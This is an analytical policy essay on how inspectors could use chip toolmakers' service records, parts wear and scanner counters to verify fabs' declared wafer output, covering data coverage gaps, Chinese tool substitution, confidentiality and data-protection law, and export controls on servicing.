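UNSCOM also had powers that inspectors of American or Chinese fabs would be unlikely to get. It could go to any location in Iraq without notice, interview staff and copy records, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). The Security Council had imposed these terms after a war and backed them with sanctions, yet Iraq still withheld the truth for years. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes military, political and economic pressure as crucial to the inspections, and such sweeping powers as unlikely to serve as a model. If a major power said that its missing spare parts had burned in a warehouse fire, inspectors might be unable to make it change its story.

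Inspectors don't need the cooperation of the inspected state to obtain suppliers' records, because they can ask the supplier's government for them. For a fab in Shanghai, they would ask the American, Dutch and Japanese governments. For a fab in Arizona, China would depend mainly on the Dutch and Japanese governments.

The parties would also need to agree in advance on how large an unexplained gap they would tolerate. In Iraq, inspectors kept finding reasons to suspect that something remained hidden, while Iraq complained that the inspectors would always want more. UNMOVIC concluded that "proving the negative is a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". Since fabs and toolmakers both make ordinary bookkeeping errors, an agreement that required every edge ring to be accounted for would probably lead to accusations against honest fabs as well as dishonest ones.

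## Production that toolmakers' records miss

Foreign companies could tell UNSCOM about Iraq's growth medium because Iraq had bought it from them. If a fab buys an etcher from a Chinese company, or gets its edge rings from a local workshop, Applied Materials and ASML have no record of the purchase. An inspector who finds that the toolmakers' records match a declaration therefore has to ask how much of the fab those records cover.

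### Measuring the gap

Completeness is the share of a fab's tools and parts that the cooperating toolmakers see. For edge rings, it is the number those toolmakers supplied divided by the number the fab used. If N counts only the rings they supplied and c is the completeness, the estimate of wafer output becomes:

W = N × L / (p × c)

The fab in the earlier example declared 240,000 wafers, which should have used up 1,200 rings. Suppose the toolmakers' records show that they supplied 1,200. If the fab got all its rings from them, the declaration is right. If they supplied only 80% of its rings, the fab used 1,500 and made 300,000 wafers. If they supplied 60%, it used 2,000 and made 400,000 wafers.

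Low completeness does limited harm if the inspector knows how low it is. An inspector who walks through the fab and finds that a fifth of the etch chambers are Chinese-made can correct for them, at least roughly. But if the inspector knows only that c is between 60% and 80%, they can't tell whether the fab made 300,000 wafers or 400,000.

Toolmakers' records are also more complete for some types of tool than for others. An inspector can calculate a fab's maximum output from complete records for just one type, provided the inspector knows how many times each wafer passes through that type of tool. Every wafer has to pass through a scanner, so if ASML services all of a fab's scanners and receives their wafer counts, its records are enough even if Chinese firms built every etcher.

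The five big toolmakers' records cover most chipmaking equipment worldwide. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP for which all five supplied data, puts their combined share of the equipment market at 80–85%. ASML accounts for 90% of immersion DUV shipments, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), which argues for tighter export controls. Both figures measure sales, so they are only a rough guide to the machines in any one fab. Inspectors would get that coverage only if all five companies cooperated. If China wanted to check the Arizona fab and the three American toolmakers refused to help, it would have to rely on ASML and Tokyo Electron.

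### Machines from Chinese makers

Coverage is shrinking in China. The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales there has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, the Hindustan Times reports. CNA's *China’s home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* gives Bernstein's estimates as 16% for 2024 and 21% for 2025. The House committee's figure of 14% for 2023 is consistent with this rise.

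The trade publication DigiTimes has a higher estimate, 35% for 2025, up from 25% in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* describes this as the share of equipment in use. That seems unlikely, because fabs keep their machines for many years, so the share in use could hardly rise ten points in a single year. Like Bernstein, DigiTimes probably counted new purchases, but in a different way.

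How complete foreign toolmakers' records are for a fab depends on which machines it uses. If Chinese toolmakers won about a fifth of sales between 2023 and 2026, they must have built well under a fifth of the machines now installed, since older ones came almost entirely from abroad. But an average across all Chinese fabs is little help in checking a particular one. Tom's Hardware reports that the government unofficially requires chipmakers to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers when they add capacity, and that the third fab of Yangtze Memory, China's largest maker of flash memory, already exceeds that share. The records are therefore likely to be least complete for the newest fabs, which an inspector would most want to check.

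The shares also differ by tool type. For 2025, Bernstein puts local supply at 31% in dry etching and 27% in deposition. China makes no commercial EUV scanners, and its first immersion DUV scanners are only now entering production. An inspector at a Chinese fab would therefore do better to start with the scanners than with edge rings.

### Self-maintenance, other people's parts and stockpiles

Even a machine from one of the five toolmakers can be largely missing from their records. If the fab's own staff maintain it, there are no visit reports, but the toolmaker still sees the orders for parts. If the fab calls in the toolmaker's engineers but buys the parts elsewhere, the toolmaker has only the visit reports. If the fab uses its own staff and also buys the parts elsewhere, the toolmaker has little more than a record of the original sale.

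There seem to be no public figures for how common self-maintenance is. The best indication is that only about a third of Applied's tools had a service subscription in 2021. Fabs may have maintained many of the others themselves, although they can also order single visits and parts. Self-maintenance is harder for scanners. The American Enterprise Institute says that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months and that ASML "often" provides it on site in China, which leaves it unclear who does the rest.

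A stockpile can hide production even when the toolmaker's records are correct, because the fab may use parts years after buying them. The fab in the example needed 240 extra rings a year for its undeclared wafers. If it bought 1,200 spare rings before the agreement began and kept them somewhere inspectors did not look, it could cheat at that rate for five years without placing a suspicious order.

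Fabs can stockpile whole machines too. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that Yangtze Memory and CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, have bought enough of ASML's DUV scanners to last through three years of expansion. ASML knows it shipped these scanners, and it will also know when they start running if its own engineers install them. Its engineers normally do, but that may change if governments restrict servicing.

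Second-hand machines are a bigger problem. A fab in another country can sell an old scanner to a dealer, who resells it, and the toolmaker may lose track of it. ASML can only estimate how many of the machines it no longer services are still running. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants to make toolmakers sell only to final users and to introduce location tracking. Neither measure would help much with machines that toolmakers shipped ten years ago.

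### How many scanners China has

The most detailed public count of China's scanners comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group that wants to ban all sales of immersion DUV scanners to China. It estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 of these immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. About 270 belong to the NXT:1980i family, which can make 7-nanometre chips if the fab exposes the finest layers several times.

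The count covers logic and memory makers but leaves out multinational companies' fabs in China, such as the large Samsung and SK Hynix plants. It counts deliveries, and nobody outside the industry seems to know how many of the scanners still run. It may also miss second-hand machines, and Tom's Hardware notes that one older version of the NXT:1980i is easy to find used.

Tom's Hardware finds the total plausible but warns that nobody can reconstruct the group's yearly figures from ASML's published accounts. The group's estimate for 2024, that Chinese fabs bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners, has some other support. ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide that year, and the House Select Committee on the CCP, which had ASML's own data, found that 70% of them, or about 90, went to China. But the group may have done the same calculation, in which case the match is not independent support for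 its estimate.

ASML could replace the estimate with a list of serial numbers in an afternoon, but the list would not cover scanners built by other companies, and China has started to build its own. In July 2026 The Information, an American technology publication, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai would make about five immersion scanners that year and around 20 in 2027. The first would go to SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, citing a single anonymous source, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

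There are reasons for doubt. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* recounts that China's official roadmap called for domestic immersion scanners before 2025. A Jefferies analyst told CNA that earlier reports of success had proved false. In the same article, Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser, pointed out that delivering a scanner is much easier than keeping it running around the clock for a year.

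Even one mediocre scanner outside ASML's records could matter. The American Enterprise Institute puts the theoretical maximum for an NXT:1980 scanner at 2.4 million passes a year. Suppose a Chinese scanner manages a quarter of that, or 600,000, and each 7-nanometre wafer needs 100 passes, all on this machine. It could then process 6,000 wafers a year. If each wafer holds 60 large processors and 40% of them work, the yield that industry insiders gave the Hindustan Times for such chips, that makes 144,000 working processors. The US government has assessed that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, though other estimates are higher and one such chip can contain two processors.

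### Two fabs that lost their engineers

The United States has cut off two Chinese memory makers from their American toolmakers. Their fabs fared quite differently, so the two cases are a useful test of whether production stops when toolmakers' service records stop.

By the autumn of 2018 Fujian Jinhua, a start-up in Jinjiang, had about 1,000 staff and a pilot line making 5,000 usable wafers a month. It was within months of starting full-scale production of about 60,000 a month. At the end of October the US government, which accused it of stealing technology from the American memory maker Micron, barred exports to it. Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018) reports that Applied's staff left the same day, KLA and Lam recalled theirs, and ASML pulled out within days, abandoning its work on a second line. Many of the fab's employees learned of the departures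 only afterwards.

Production did not stop at once. Jinhua planned to continue, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura kept shipping equipment. But Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that the fab would run out of imported materials and halt by March 2019. Jinhua's Taiwanese partner UMC, which had supplied the manufacturing know-how, had also brought home more than 200 of its roughly 300 engineers. Because Jinhua was losing materials and engineers as well, we cannot tell how long it would have lasted if it had lost only the toolmakers.

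Jinhua later reopened, and by 2025 it was making small batches of lower-grade DRAM with help from Huawei, according to Nikkei Asia's *China makes inroads in DRAM chips in challenge to Samsung and Micron*. An inspector who had closed the file in 2019, after the last American engineer left, would have missed this production.

Yangtze Memory was in a much stronger position when new US rules hit it in October 2022. It already made advanced flash memory, in which the cells are stacked in layers. The rules required a licence to supply lines that made chips with 128 layers or more. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* relays a report that KLA and Lam withdrew dozens of support staff and paused upgrades. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* cites one person familiar with the matter who expected some lines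 to keep running on stockpiled components.

In 2023 Yangtze Memory was working with Chinese equipment makers on substitutes for important parts of its Lam machines, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. It had to raise more capital after spending about $7 billion on coping with the sanctions, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #YMTC*. TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024) reported that by 2024 the company had moved much of its production to tools from three Chinese firms, Naura, AMEC and Piotech, while still relying on key machines from ASML and Lam. It had also brought out chips with 232 layers. In May 2026 it was preparing a stock market listing, according to Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026).

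The withdrawal was only partial, because Dutch and Japanese toolmakers were mostly free to go on serving restricted Chinese fabs. An inspector with every toolmaker's files would probably have seen the American records for Yangtze Memory's advanced lines stop while some Dutch and Japanese records continued. An inspector with only Lam's files might have concluded that the fab was closing, even though its engineers were fitting Chinese parts to Lam's etchers.

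These cases suggest that an established fab with money and spare parts can keep etchers and deposition tools running without the toolmaker. They don't show the same for scanners, because no Chinese fab is known to have run a fleet of ASML scanners for years without ASML. IO+ reports that yields would degrade within 12 to 18 months. But a pseudonymous lithography veteran told the Hindustan Times that Aishengna would probably take over the machines and could hire ASML's local staff.

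### A year without a service call

Suppose ASML has had no service call for an immersion scanner in Shanghai for a year, and the scanner's remote connection has been off throughout. With service due every six months, the scanner should have been serviced twice. A light source in heavy use would also have needed new parts. The scanner may be idle, somebody else may be maintaining it, or it may have moved to another fab.

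ASML's records alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but an inspector can come close to distinguishing them with one visit to the declared location. The inspector looks for the machine's serial number, reads its lifetime wafer counter, and compares the reading with the one in ASML's last visit report.

| Explanation | Serial number | Lifetime counter since the last visit report | Clue without a visit |
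|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Present | Almost unchanged | No orders for light-source parts from anyone |
| Maintained by others | Present | Much higher | Orders to other suppliers; former ASML engineers on the payroll |
| Moved | Absent | Unavailable | Records of heavy transport; service requests from another address |

An inspector can use the serial number to tell whether a scanner has been moved, and the counter to tell whether it has been running. If someone has tampered with the counter, wear on the light source and optics should still give a rough idea of how much the scanner has been used. The fab may have run the scanner for a year without maintenance and accepted more faulty chips, in which case the counter would be higher but the fab would have ordered no parts. It may also have taken the scanner apart to keep others running. The inspector would then find an empty space or a stripped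 frame, and would need to trace the parts.

If the fab refuses a visit, the only evidence left is the clues in the last column, and each has an innocent explanation. A lack of records from a scanner is a weak warning sign on its own, because a scanner bought for later expansion may stay crated for years. It would be a stronger sign for an EUV scanner, and given the monitoring that ASML described in Washington, the company would probably ask questions within days.

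### What Hua Hong makes in Fab 6

Inspectors may also know where a tool is, and that the toolmaker services it regularly, without knowing what it is used to make. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered several toolmakers, reportedly including Applied, Lam and KLA, to halt certain shipments to two Hua Hong facilities. US officials believed the facilities might make China's most advanced chips, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax.

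The website of Huali, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business, lists one of them, Fab 6 in Shanghai, as a plant for 28- and 22-nanometre chips. But Huali had begun developing 7-nanometre chips there the year before, and planned to have capacity for a few thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei was planning to move some of its AI chip production to Hua Hong.

Service records would have been little help in spotting the change. The NXT:1980i scanners that Chinese fabs bought in bulk, purportedly for older kinds of chip, can also make 7-nanometre chips. If a 7-nanometre wafer takes 100 exposures and a 28-nanometre wafer takes 50 (both figures are illustrative), 3,000 wafers at 7 nanometres need as many exposures as 6,000 at 28. Hua Hong could declare 6,000 wafers of 28-nanometre chips, make 3,000 wafers of 7-nanometre AI processors instead, and ASML's counters would still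 match the declaration.

An inspector might find hints in other files. Exposing a layer repeatedly also requires extra etching and deposition, so the etchers would do more work per scanner pass. The fab might also order upgrades that align successive exposures more precisely. But it can attribute either sign to a change in its older products. The American Enterprise Institute also notes that Chinese engineers reportedly develop their own tools for making 7-nanometre chips on ASML's machines. Testing samples from the production line would be a far more direct check.

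The other facility, Fab 8a, does not appear on the company's website, and Reuters' sources believed it was still under construction. Toolmakers' files could be very useful here, because a toolmaker that has agreed to deliver etchers to a building knows the building exists, even if no one has declared it.

### Fabs outside the records

Toolmakers' records are therefore much more useful for exposing undeclared production than for ruling it out. If a fab declares a scanner idle and ASML's log shows it exposing 2,000 wafers a day, the fab needs to explain the discrepancy, even if the records miss many other machines. But even if the logs match the declarations at every declared fab, there could still be an undeclared fab with machines that none of the cooperating toolmakers services.

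Inspectors could narrow the possibilities by accounting for every scanner that ASML has shipped to China. If all of them were in declared fabs, in storage or scrapped, a hidden fab would have to get its scanners second-hand from abroad, from Nikon or from a Chinese maker. Finding enough would be seriously difficult in 2026, when the Chinese maker Aishengna expects to build only about five. Each later year of Chinese production would make ASML's list a less complete record of the scanners in China.

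An agreement could also require Aishengna, Naura and the other Chinese toolmakers to open their files. That would make the records more complete, but foreign inspectors would be relying on a state-owned company to report on fabs largely owned by the same state.

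## Who may disclose service data, and what it would reveal

A toolmaker may have the figures an inspector needs but not be free to share them. For example, ASML might have a copy of a scanner's log in the Netherlands, while the fab has a contractual right to keep the contents secret and a government has the power to order their release. In most legal systems, nobody owns a wafer count the way a company owns a scanner. Rights over the data come mainly from the service contract and trade-secret law, with some additional rules in the European Union and China.

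### What a fab agrees to when it buys from Applied

Applied Materials (2025) has standard terms of sale for equipment, parts and service, dated 3 March 2025. A customer as large as TSMC or Samsung presumably negotiates its own version of them.

Under the terms, the fab agrees to give Applied data from its products and services to support the service work. Applied may use and even disclose the data for benchmarking, business and product development. But it may not disclose the data in a way that lets a third party identify the customer or connect the data to its business. Applied could probably publish the average life of an edge ring across many unnamed fabs, which would help inspectors estimate L, the number of passes one ring survives. It could not say how many rings a named fab had used. Fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips, so even an average across unnamed fabs might be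 easy to trace to them.

The confidentiality clause is stricter. Each company may share the other's confidential information only with affiliates, and with employees, contractors and representatives who need it to carry out the contract or use the products. This list does not include arms inspectors. The contract and "the activities contemplated herein" are also confidential, so the fact that an engineer visited on a particular day probably is too. These duties continue after the contract ends.

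The clause treats what an engineer sees in the fab as confidential only if the fab says so at the time and confirms it in writing within 30 days. Applied also rejects any form that the fab makes visitors sign at the gate, unless the form is attached to Applied's quotation. So if an engineer noticed a row of undeclared etchers, the clause might not protect that information. Reporting it could still breach trade-secret law or the engineer's employment contract, and few people would want to take that risk.

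The most useful exception for inspectors is disclosure required by law. Applied may release confidential information if a law or a tribunal with jurisdiction requires it, but not merely because an inspectorate asks. Its definition of law includes international rules and government orders, so a treaty could allow disclosure, although most countries would need a domestic law to bind a private company.

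Applied must also tell the fab about the demand as soon as reasonably possible, give it a chance to contest the disclosure, and cooperate if it does. If inspectors asked about one etcher in February, the fab would learn what they suspected and might correct its declaration before they saw the file. A standing duty to report on every machine every month would avoid this, because a routine notice wouldn't show the fab what inspectors suspected.

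Two other clauses cover replaced parts and remote video support. Replaced parts become Applied's property and normally go back to it, so Applied might be able to let an inspector measure a worn ring. But the fab has to clean off chemical residues before returning a part, which would remove some of the evidence of which process wore it out. Neither company may record remote video support, so a session in which an engineer looks around the inside of a machine leaves no pictures.

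If a fab thought Applied had disclosed too much, the law governing its claim would depend on which Applied company had sold it the parts or service. California law applies if the seller was the American parent, English law if it was the Irish subsidiary, and Chinese law if it was one of the subsidiaries in China. Whichever law applies, either side may take the dispute to confidential arbitration in San Francisco. To protect confidential information, either side may also go straight to any court with jurisdiction, and both accept the courts of Santa Clara County, California, for this purpose.

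### What a rival could learn

Fabs guard this data because competitors and customers could use it too.

| Record | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|
| Installation and relocation records | Capacity, and when new capacity will start |
| Order forecasts | Planned expansion; Applied asks customers for a two-year equipment forecast, updated every quarter |
| Wafer and pulse counters | Utilisation |
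| Wafer counters combined with declared wafer starts | Passes per wafer, and so part of the process |
| Parts orders | Changes in recipes or materials |
| Fault logs and visit reports | Yield trouble, such as repeated alignment faults |
| Recipe and file names in machine logs | Customers, if the names contain product codes |

A phone company that knows a fab is running at 60% of capacity can push for a lower price. Regulators might object if competing fabs learned one another's current output, because the fabs could then coordinate prices more easily.

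The number of passes per wafer is more sensitive. If a fab starts 4,500 wafers a month and its EUV scanners record 90,000 passes, each wafer makes about 20. If the monthly count later settles at 99,000 with the same number of starts, the fab has probably added two EUV layers. Unfortunately, inspectors need passes per wafer more than any other number when they estimate output from worn parts.

A rival state could instead use the files to tighten export controls. Visit reports from a fab like Yangtze Memory's would show which of Lam's parts the fab's engineers had replaced with Chinese ones and which they had not. American officials could then target the parts the engineers had not replaced.

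Delaying disclosure would reduce some of these risks. Last year's utilisation figures are of little use in this month's price negotiations, but an inspector can still compare them with last year's declaration. Layer counts and recipes stay valuable for longer, because a fab may sell chips made with the same process for a decade.

ASML already protects the data in transit. Reback and Gerhardt list encryption, integrity and authenticity among its requirements for the remote connection. These don't stop someone with legitimate access at either end from leaking the data, and both of the best-known leaks through toolmakers involved people.

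### Samsung's secrets and Applied's Korean staff

In February 2010, South Korean prosecutors indicted 18 people over the alleged leak of Samsung's chip technology to its rival Hynix. *SKorean, US firms embroiled in chip espionage case* (Olsen, 2010) reports that the suspects included employees of Applied and its Korean subsidiary. Both chipmakers were Applied's customers, so its staff could learn things from one that the other would want to know.

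The criminal penalties were mild. CDRinfo, relaying the Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that almost three years later a Seoul court gave suspended prison terms of up to a year to four people: a Samsung employee, two Hynix workers and someone from a subcontractor. Of the 95 leaked secrets, 13 had allegedly reached Hynix.

Applied Materials stated that neither it nor any subsidiary was a defendant, but the affair still cost it money. Samsung had accounted for about 10% of its sales in the 2009 financial year, and the two companies settled their potential civil claims in November 2010. The agreement, included in Applied Materials' *Form 10-Q/A* (2011), gave Samsung rebates based on how much it bought over roughly three years, along with credits for parts and upgrades. The public version leaves out the amounts. A toolmaker that gave a customer's data to inspectors without a clear legal duty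 could expect similar pressure, whether or not the customer had a good case in court.

### TSMC's secrets and Tokyo Electron

The second case is recent, and the sentences were far heavier. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, which wanted to supply etchers for TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Prosecutors said that between 2023 and 2025 Chen repeatedly asked two engineers still at TSMC for technical secrets, according to *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (謝, 2026), a report for Taiwan's Central News Agency. He photographed the material so that Tokyo Electron could improve its etchers and qualify them for mass production. The judge said Chen was believed to have used his relationships with former colleagues, according to WOKV.

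Prosecutors later found TSMC secrets on a Tokyo Electron hard drive. An employee there had deleted images that Chen had taken, but the files reappeared for reasons nobody has explained. The employee reported this to the company, which told the investigators.

In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison. The Standard's *Taiwan court hands out jail terms of up to 10 years* reports that three other former TSMC employees received two to six years. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) confirms that the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen and one of those three on 30 July, making their sentences final. The employee who deleted the images received a suspended ten-month sentence, and her appeal was still pending.

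The court also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million, which Newsday (2026) converts to $4.8 million. 聯合新聞網's *台積電洩密案 東京威力公司不上訴確定* reports that the court suspended the fine for three years on condition that the subsidiary pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. The subsidiary had admitted the offence and did not appeal.

Tokyo Electron maintains that the case revealed no organised involvement by the company and that no secrets reached third parties (高, *台積電2奈米機密保護案裁決出爐*). This is compatible with the admission, because prosecutors charged the subsidiary with failing to supervise Chen. The company has since announced round-the-clock monitoring by internal and external experts to detect leaks.

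Accusations of this kind do not always succeed. Korean prosecutors accused Orbotech, which makes inspection machines for display factories, and several of its employees of stealing secrets from LG and Samsung. Globes' *Orbotech acquitted of Korean industrial espionage charges* reports that the court acquitted the company and five employees and fined one employee $10,000 for lesser violations.

Neither of the chip cases seems to have involved service records. The TSMC secrets were manufacturing process details, which are worth far more to a competitor than a wafer count. But a fab's security manager would still conclude from both cases that every additional person with access is a risk. The forgotten files on the hard drive are another reason for an inspectorate to avoid collecting copies it doesn't need.

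### The law in Ireland, Arizona and Shanghai

World Trade Organization members must protect secret information if it has commercial value because it is secret and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Wafer counts and layer numbers would often qualify. Trade-secret laws generally allow disclosures that another law requires, however, which makes them less of an obstacle to inspectors. The EU's 2016 trade-secret directive, for example, leaves in place rules that make companies disclose information to public authorities in the public interest. A toolmaker that volunteered the same data would have much less legal protection.

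The EU Data Act also limits the disclosure of data from scanners in Ireland, where Intel makes chips. Its main rules have applied since September 2025 and cover connected products sold in the EU, meaning machines that collect data about their own use and can transmit it. The manufacturer may use this data only as its contract with the user allows, and may give it to third parties only to fulfil that contract. ASML therefore could not send an Irish fab's counters to an inspector on its own initiative.

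However, the Act also gives the user the right to have the manufacturer send the data to someone else. The fab could tell ASML to send its counter readings directly to an auditor, so that the fab's staff never handle the copy. That would be better evidence than a spreadsheet from the fab, although someone could still have tampered with the counter. The recipient must be acting in the course of a trade, business or profession, so a commercial auditor fits the wording better than an intergovernmental inspectorate. ASML can refuse in exceptional cases where disclosure would probably expose its trade secrets and cause it serious economic damage. This exception might cover detailed sensor data but would be unlikely to cover a wafer count.

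Public bodies in the EU can also demand data under the Act when they have an exceptional need for it, mainly in public emergencies. Routine checks on a chip factory would not qualify.

The Data Act does not cover a scanner that ASML delivers to Arizona. Contract and trade-secret law apply there, and the US government can use the Defense Production Act to make companies answer surveys about their industry. China has no such power over an Arizona fab, so it would have to rely on the agreement or ask the Dutch government to obtain ASML's copies of the service records.

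China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is the largest obstacle to disclosing service data from a scanner in Shanghai. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. Serious violations can bring a fine of up to five million yuan and the loss of a business licence. ASML's Chinese subsidiary would have to obey Article 36 even if Dutch or American officials ordered it to hand over the data.

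It is unclear whether an international inspectorate would count as a law-enforcement body, so a careful company would assume that it did and ask for approval. An agreement that China had signed could settle the question in advance, because the article also covers foreign requests made under treaties. Data that ASML had already copied to the Netherlands is not "stored" in China in the ordinary sense, but ASML may have needed permission to send it abroad if the authorities classed it as important data.

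| Scanner in | Main rules on its data | Who could compel disclosure | Easiest lawful route for an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Contract, trade-secret law, EU Data Act | Irish, Dutch and, in emergencies, EU authorities | The fab instructs ASML to send the data to an auditor |
| Arizona | Contract, trade-secret law | US authorities; Dutch authorities for copies in the Netherlands | A US law carrying out the agreement |
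| Shanghai | Contract, trade-secret law, Data Security Law | Chinese authorities; Dutch authorities for copies in the Netherlands | Chinese approval, given once in the agreement |

If both the host state and the toolmaker's home state want the data shared, they can remove nearly all of these barriers. It is harder to deal with a state that agrees at first and later changes its mind. China could withdraw its approval, or Washington could tell Applied to stop reporting on American fabs. Inspectors could then count only on records that had already left the country.

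### Data that governments have already obtained

During the chip shortage of 2021, the US Department of Commerce asked companies throughout the chip supply chain for information, including their production, stocks, order backlogs and largest customers, and gave them about six weeks to reply. Answering was voluntary, but the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that she could compel companies if too few replied. TSMC replied by the deadline and said it had disclosed no data on specific customers. The department reported industry-wide figures in January 2022. Chip buyers' median stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

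A government therefore obtained production data from foreign chipmakers quickly and without a treaty, and published it in a form that exposed no single company. But the figures came from the fabs themselves, so they resembled declarations more than a check on them. The threat of compulsion probably helped, and an inspectorate might not be able to make a similar threat.

Toolmakers' own data on Chinese fabs has also reached the US government. All five big toolmakers supplied sales data to the House Select Committee on the CCP for its 2025 report. The committee published mostly shares and totals, but readers could use them to estimate how many immersion scanners ASML had sold to China in a year. The 2026 order against Applied was more specific, naming SMIC and giving the number of tools it had bought. Chinese negotiators would presumably cite both cases if someone proposed sending service data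 abroad too.

### Ways to disclose less

An inspector who wants to check one number does not need the whole service file. Several methods can limit what the toolmaker discloses, and they differ mainly in whom the inspector has to trust.

The simplest way to reveal less is to report totals. ASML could give the inspectorate one monthly figure for all the immersion passes in a fab, without saying which scanner made them or when. This would hide breakdowns and maintenance problems, but the inspectorate could still work out the passes per wafer by dividing the total by the declared wafer starts. Combining several fabs in one total hides more, but if two companies share a total, each can subtract its own passes to find the other's. The inspectorate also has to trust the toolmaker to add up the passes correctly. ASML gave totals in the 2026 dispute over a suspected EUV scanner in China, and they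 did not persuade the officials who distrusted ASML.

Yes-or-no answers reveal less than the count itself. Suppose the fab declares 400,000 passes for the month, the inspector sends this figure to ASML, and ASML answers whether its own count is within 5%. If the answer is yes, the inspector learns almost nothing beyond what the fab declared. But repeated questions would reveal the count. Someone who knew only that it was between zero and 512,000 could ask whether it was above 256,000, keep halving the remaining range, and know the count to within 500 after ten questions. The agreement should therefore allow only one question for each declared figure.

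The drawback is that a toolmaker could easily give a false yes, and the answer would leave inspectors nothing to examine. Inspectors should not accept this kind of unsupported assurance from a company in Applied's position.

#### Sealing the records first

Cryptography can make such answers harder to fake. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one digit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its fingerprint. Each month, before the fab submits its declaration, the toolmaker would calculate a fingerprint of each machine's record and send only the fingerprints to the inspectorate. If an inspector later asked for a record, the toolmaker would hand it over, and the inspector would recalculate the fingerprint to check that the record had not changed.

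The toolmaker has to add a long random number to each record before sealing it, and keep that number secret until the record is opened. Without it, the record would contain only the serial number, the month and the count. A scanner's monthly count has only 100,000 or so possible values, so an outsider who knew the serial number and the month could fingerprint every possible count in about a second and see which one matched.

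Inspectors could then open a small sample. Suppose the fab seals its own monthly figures for each machine in the same way, producing 1,000 records in a year, and 20 of these list a machine as idle when it was running. An inspector who opened 100 records at random, along with the toolmaker's matching ones, would have an 88% chance of finding at least one mismatch. The other 900 would stay secret. With a more advanced technique, the zero-knowledge proof, the toolmaker could prove, without opening any of its sealed counts, that they add up to no more than the declared total.

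Sealing a record stops the toolmaker from adjusting its figures after it sees the declaration, but it does not make the record true. If the fab had reset a counter before the toolmaker read it, the fingerprint would preserve the wrong number. Sealing would also give China much of what it would gain from live copies of an Arizona fab's logs, while the production data stayed with the toolmaker. A thousand machines would generate only 384 kilobytes of fingerprints a year, so every party to the agreement could keep a full set at home.

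#### An auditor inside the toolmaker

Unlike a fingerprint, a human auditor can ask why a counter went backwards. The auditor would work in the toolmaker's offices, read the original files and tell the inspectorate only whether they supported the declaration. Companies already let accountants examine confidential sales records in a similar way.

Applied's standard terms would let a treaty auditor see the records only if the fab consented or the law required it, because the auditor would not be helping to carry out the sales contract. It would also be hard to find an auditor everyone trusted. China would doubt an American auditor's report on an Arizona fab, and Washington would be unlikely to let a Chinese auditor read Applied's files. A team with one auditor from each country could work, but each would then see the other country's industrial secrets. The prison sentences in Taiwan might discourage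 an auditor from selling those secrets, but an auditor working for a government might never be tried.

| Method | What the inspector learns | What leaks | What the inspector still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals by fab | Passes or parts per month | Utilisation and passes per wafer | The toolmaker's figures and addition |
| Yes-or-no answers | Whether the declaration is about right | Very little, if questions are limited | The toolmaker's word |
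| Sealed records | Whether sampled records match | The opened sample | The original counter readings |
| Auditor | Whether the files support the declaration, and often why not | Little in the report, potentially everything through the auditor | The auditor's honesty and the toolmaker's openness |

A sensible agreement would probably combine these methods. Toolmakers would seal every record monthly and answer one yes-or-no question for each declared figure. If the answer was no, or if the fab came up in a random draw, a joint team of auditors would open the relevant records on the toolmaker's premises. In most months, a fab that declared honestly would reveal little beyond its declaration, though it would still have to let the toolmaker read its counters. The toolmaker would also need its own government's permission to keep servicing the machines.

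## Export controls on servicing and spare parts

A toolmaker can collect service records only while it may legally service the machines. American toolmakers have lost that permission at China's most advanced fabs, while Dutch and Japanese ones mostly still have it. The MATCH Act, which the US Congress was close to passing in December 2026, would bring the remaining visits under American control. Its supporters want China to make fewer advanced chips, but if ASML's engineers stop visiting a fab, they will also stop writing service reports about it.

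### Who may service what in China

Two sections of the US Export Administration Regulations matter most for servicing. Section 744.23, which covers goods, software and technology, requires an exporter to have a licence to send anything that falls under US export rules to a fab in China if it knows that the fab makes advanced chips. These are logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and below, flash memory with 128 or more layers, and the densest DRAM. The requirement depends on the fab, not the part, so it covers a cheap seal as well as a new etcher. For Chinese-owned fabs, officials start from a presumption of refusal.

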